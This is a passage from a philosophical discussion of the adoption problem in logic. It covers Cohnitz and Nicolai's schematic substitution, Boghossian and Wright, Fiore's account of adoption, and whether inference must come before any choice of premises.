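Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, ask which rules the problem affects. They imagine someone who cannot infer from "this piece of paper is white" that something is white. We tell her that if a description is true of a particular thing, then there is something it is true of. She puts "white" and "this piece of paper" into the pattern, applies modus ponens and concludes that something is white, so she did not need the new rule in order to learn it.

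The same recipe works for many other rules. An intuitionist could use it to adopt the classical rule for inferring P from "not not-P". The learner needs modus ponens and the ability to fill in the blanks of a pattern, an ability Cohnitz and Nicolai call schematic substitution. They argue that it is much weaker than universal instantiation and that anyone who speaks a language already has it. A person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam" by putting the names into the same pattern in a different order.

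This may even offer Harry a way to learn universal instantiation. We could give him the pattern "if all Fs are G, and this is F, then this is G" and let him fill in "raven" and "black". The blanks show that the rule is general, so we don't have to use his defective "every". Whether this works depends on whether he can understand the blanks without already having our "all". Boghossian and Wright think filling in a pattern is arguably a special case of universal instantiation. Cohnitz and Nicolai treat it as a skill with language, which seems right for names in ordinary sentences but is less clear for patterns that stand for rules, because Harry also has to see that the pattern holds *however* he fills it in.

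Cohnitz and Nicolai conclude that nobody could adopt modus ponens and substitution from nothing, but that this does not undermine Quine's view. Most proposals to change logic drop or restrict rules, and the people who make them already have these basic skills. Quine also did not think that people got their first logic by accepting statements. Cohnitz and Nicolai compare this to our trust in our senses. Perhaps we have to trust our senses before we can learn anything from them, but we can still learn from them that they sometimes mislead us.

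This comparison holds for restricting a rule but not for rejecting it completely. We correct one perception by relying on others, so we never stop trusting the senses altogether. Boghossian and Wright say much the same about modus ponens. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Cohnitz and Nicolai also expect every workable logic to keep some form of modus ponens.

Fiore accepts that logic is special, that we did not get our logic by accepting principles and drawing their consequences, and that basic inference does not work by consulting rules. But he denies that this means we can never revise our reasoning by accepting new principles. He also proposes a different definition of adoption, on which people can sometimes adopt even modus ponens and universal instantiation. Kripke's definition is strict because it excludes anyone who has ever made an inference by the rule. Someone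 who had used modus ponens only when talking about the weather could not adopt it for anything else.

Kripke's version also leaves open whether experience can *confirm* laws of logic. As Boghossian and Wright point out, success in science could support a habit of reasoning however we acquired it. But they think their own version of the problem does count against Quine.

### Inference comes before premises

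Popper held that the rationalist starts from a decision, and some Christian critics of Rand held that everyone must choose a first principle on faith. The adoption problem shows that such choices have a limit. A geometer can choose her axioms, but she has to make inferences to get theorems from them, and she cannot have acquired her first way of inferring by choosing an axiom. Contrasting logic with geometry, Kripke says, "You need logic in order to draw these consequences." Some practice of inference therefore comes before any choice of premises. Sextus's mode of hypothesis does not apply to such a practice, because nobody chose to assume it.

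It does not follow that the practice is sound. The man who infers from a wet street that it rained may have reasoned that way since childhood, without choosing to. If all his rules were as bad as this one, Kripke's argument would apply to him too, and he could not correct them by accepting a statement of modus ponens. Modus ponens does have an advantage over his rule, since we can criticize his rule without using it but seem unable to criticize any theory without using some form of modus ponens. But a rule could have that advantage and still sometimes lead from truths to falsehoods.

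Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, questions whether logical principles have a fundamental role in our reasoning at all. She thinks we need a clearer idea of what basic inferences are before we take a position on how to justify the principles. If she is right, the principle "from P and 'if P then Q', infer Q" may describe how we reason without guiding us, and a proof that it is valid would not explain why we were entitled to reason that way before we had the proof.
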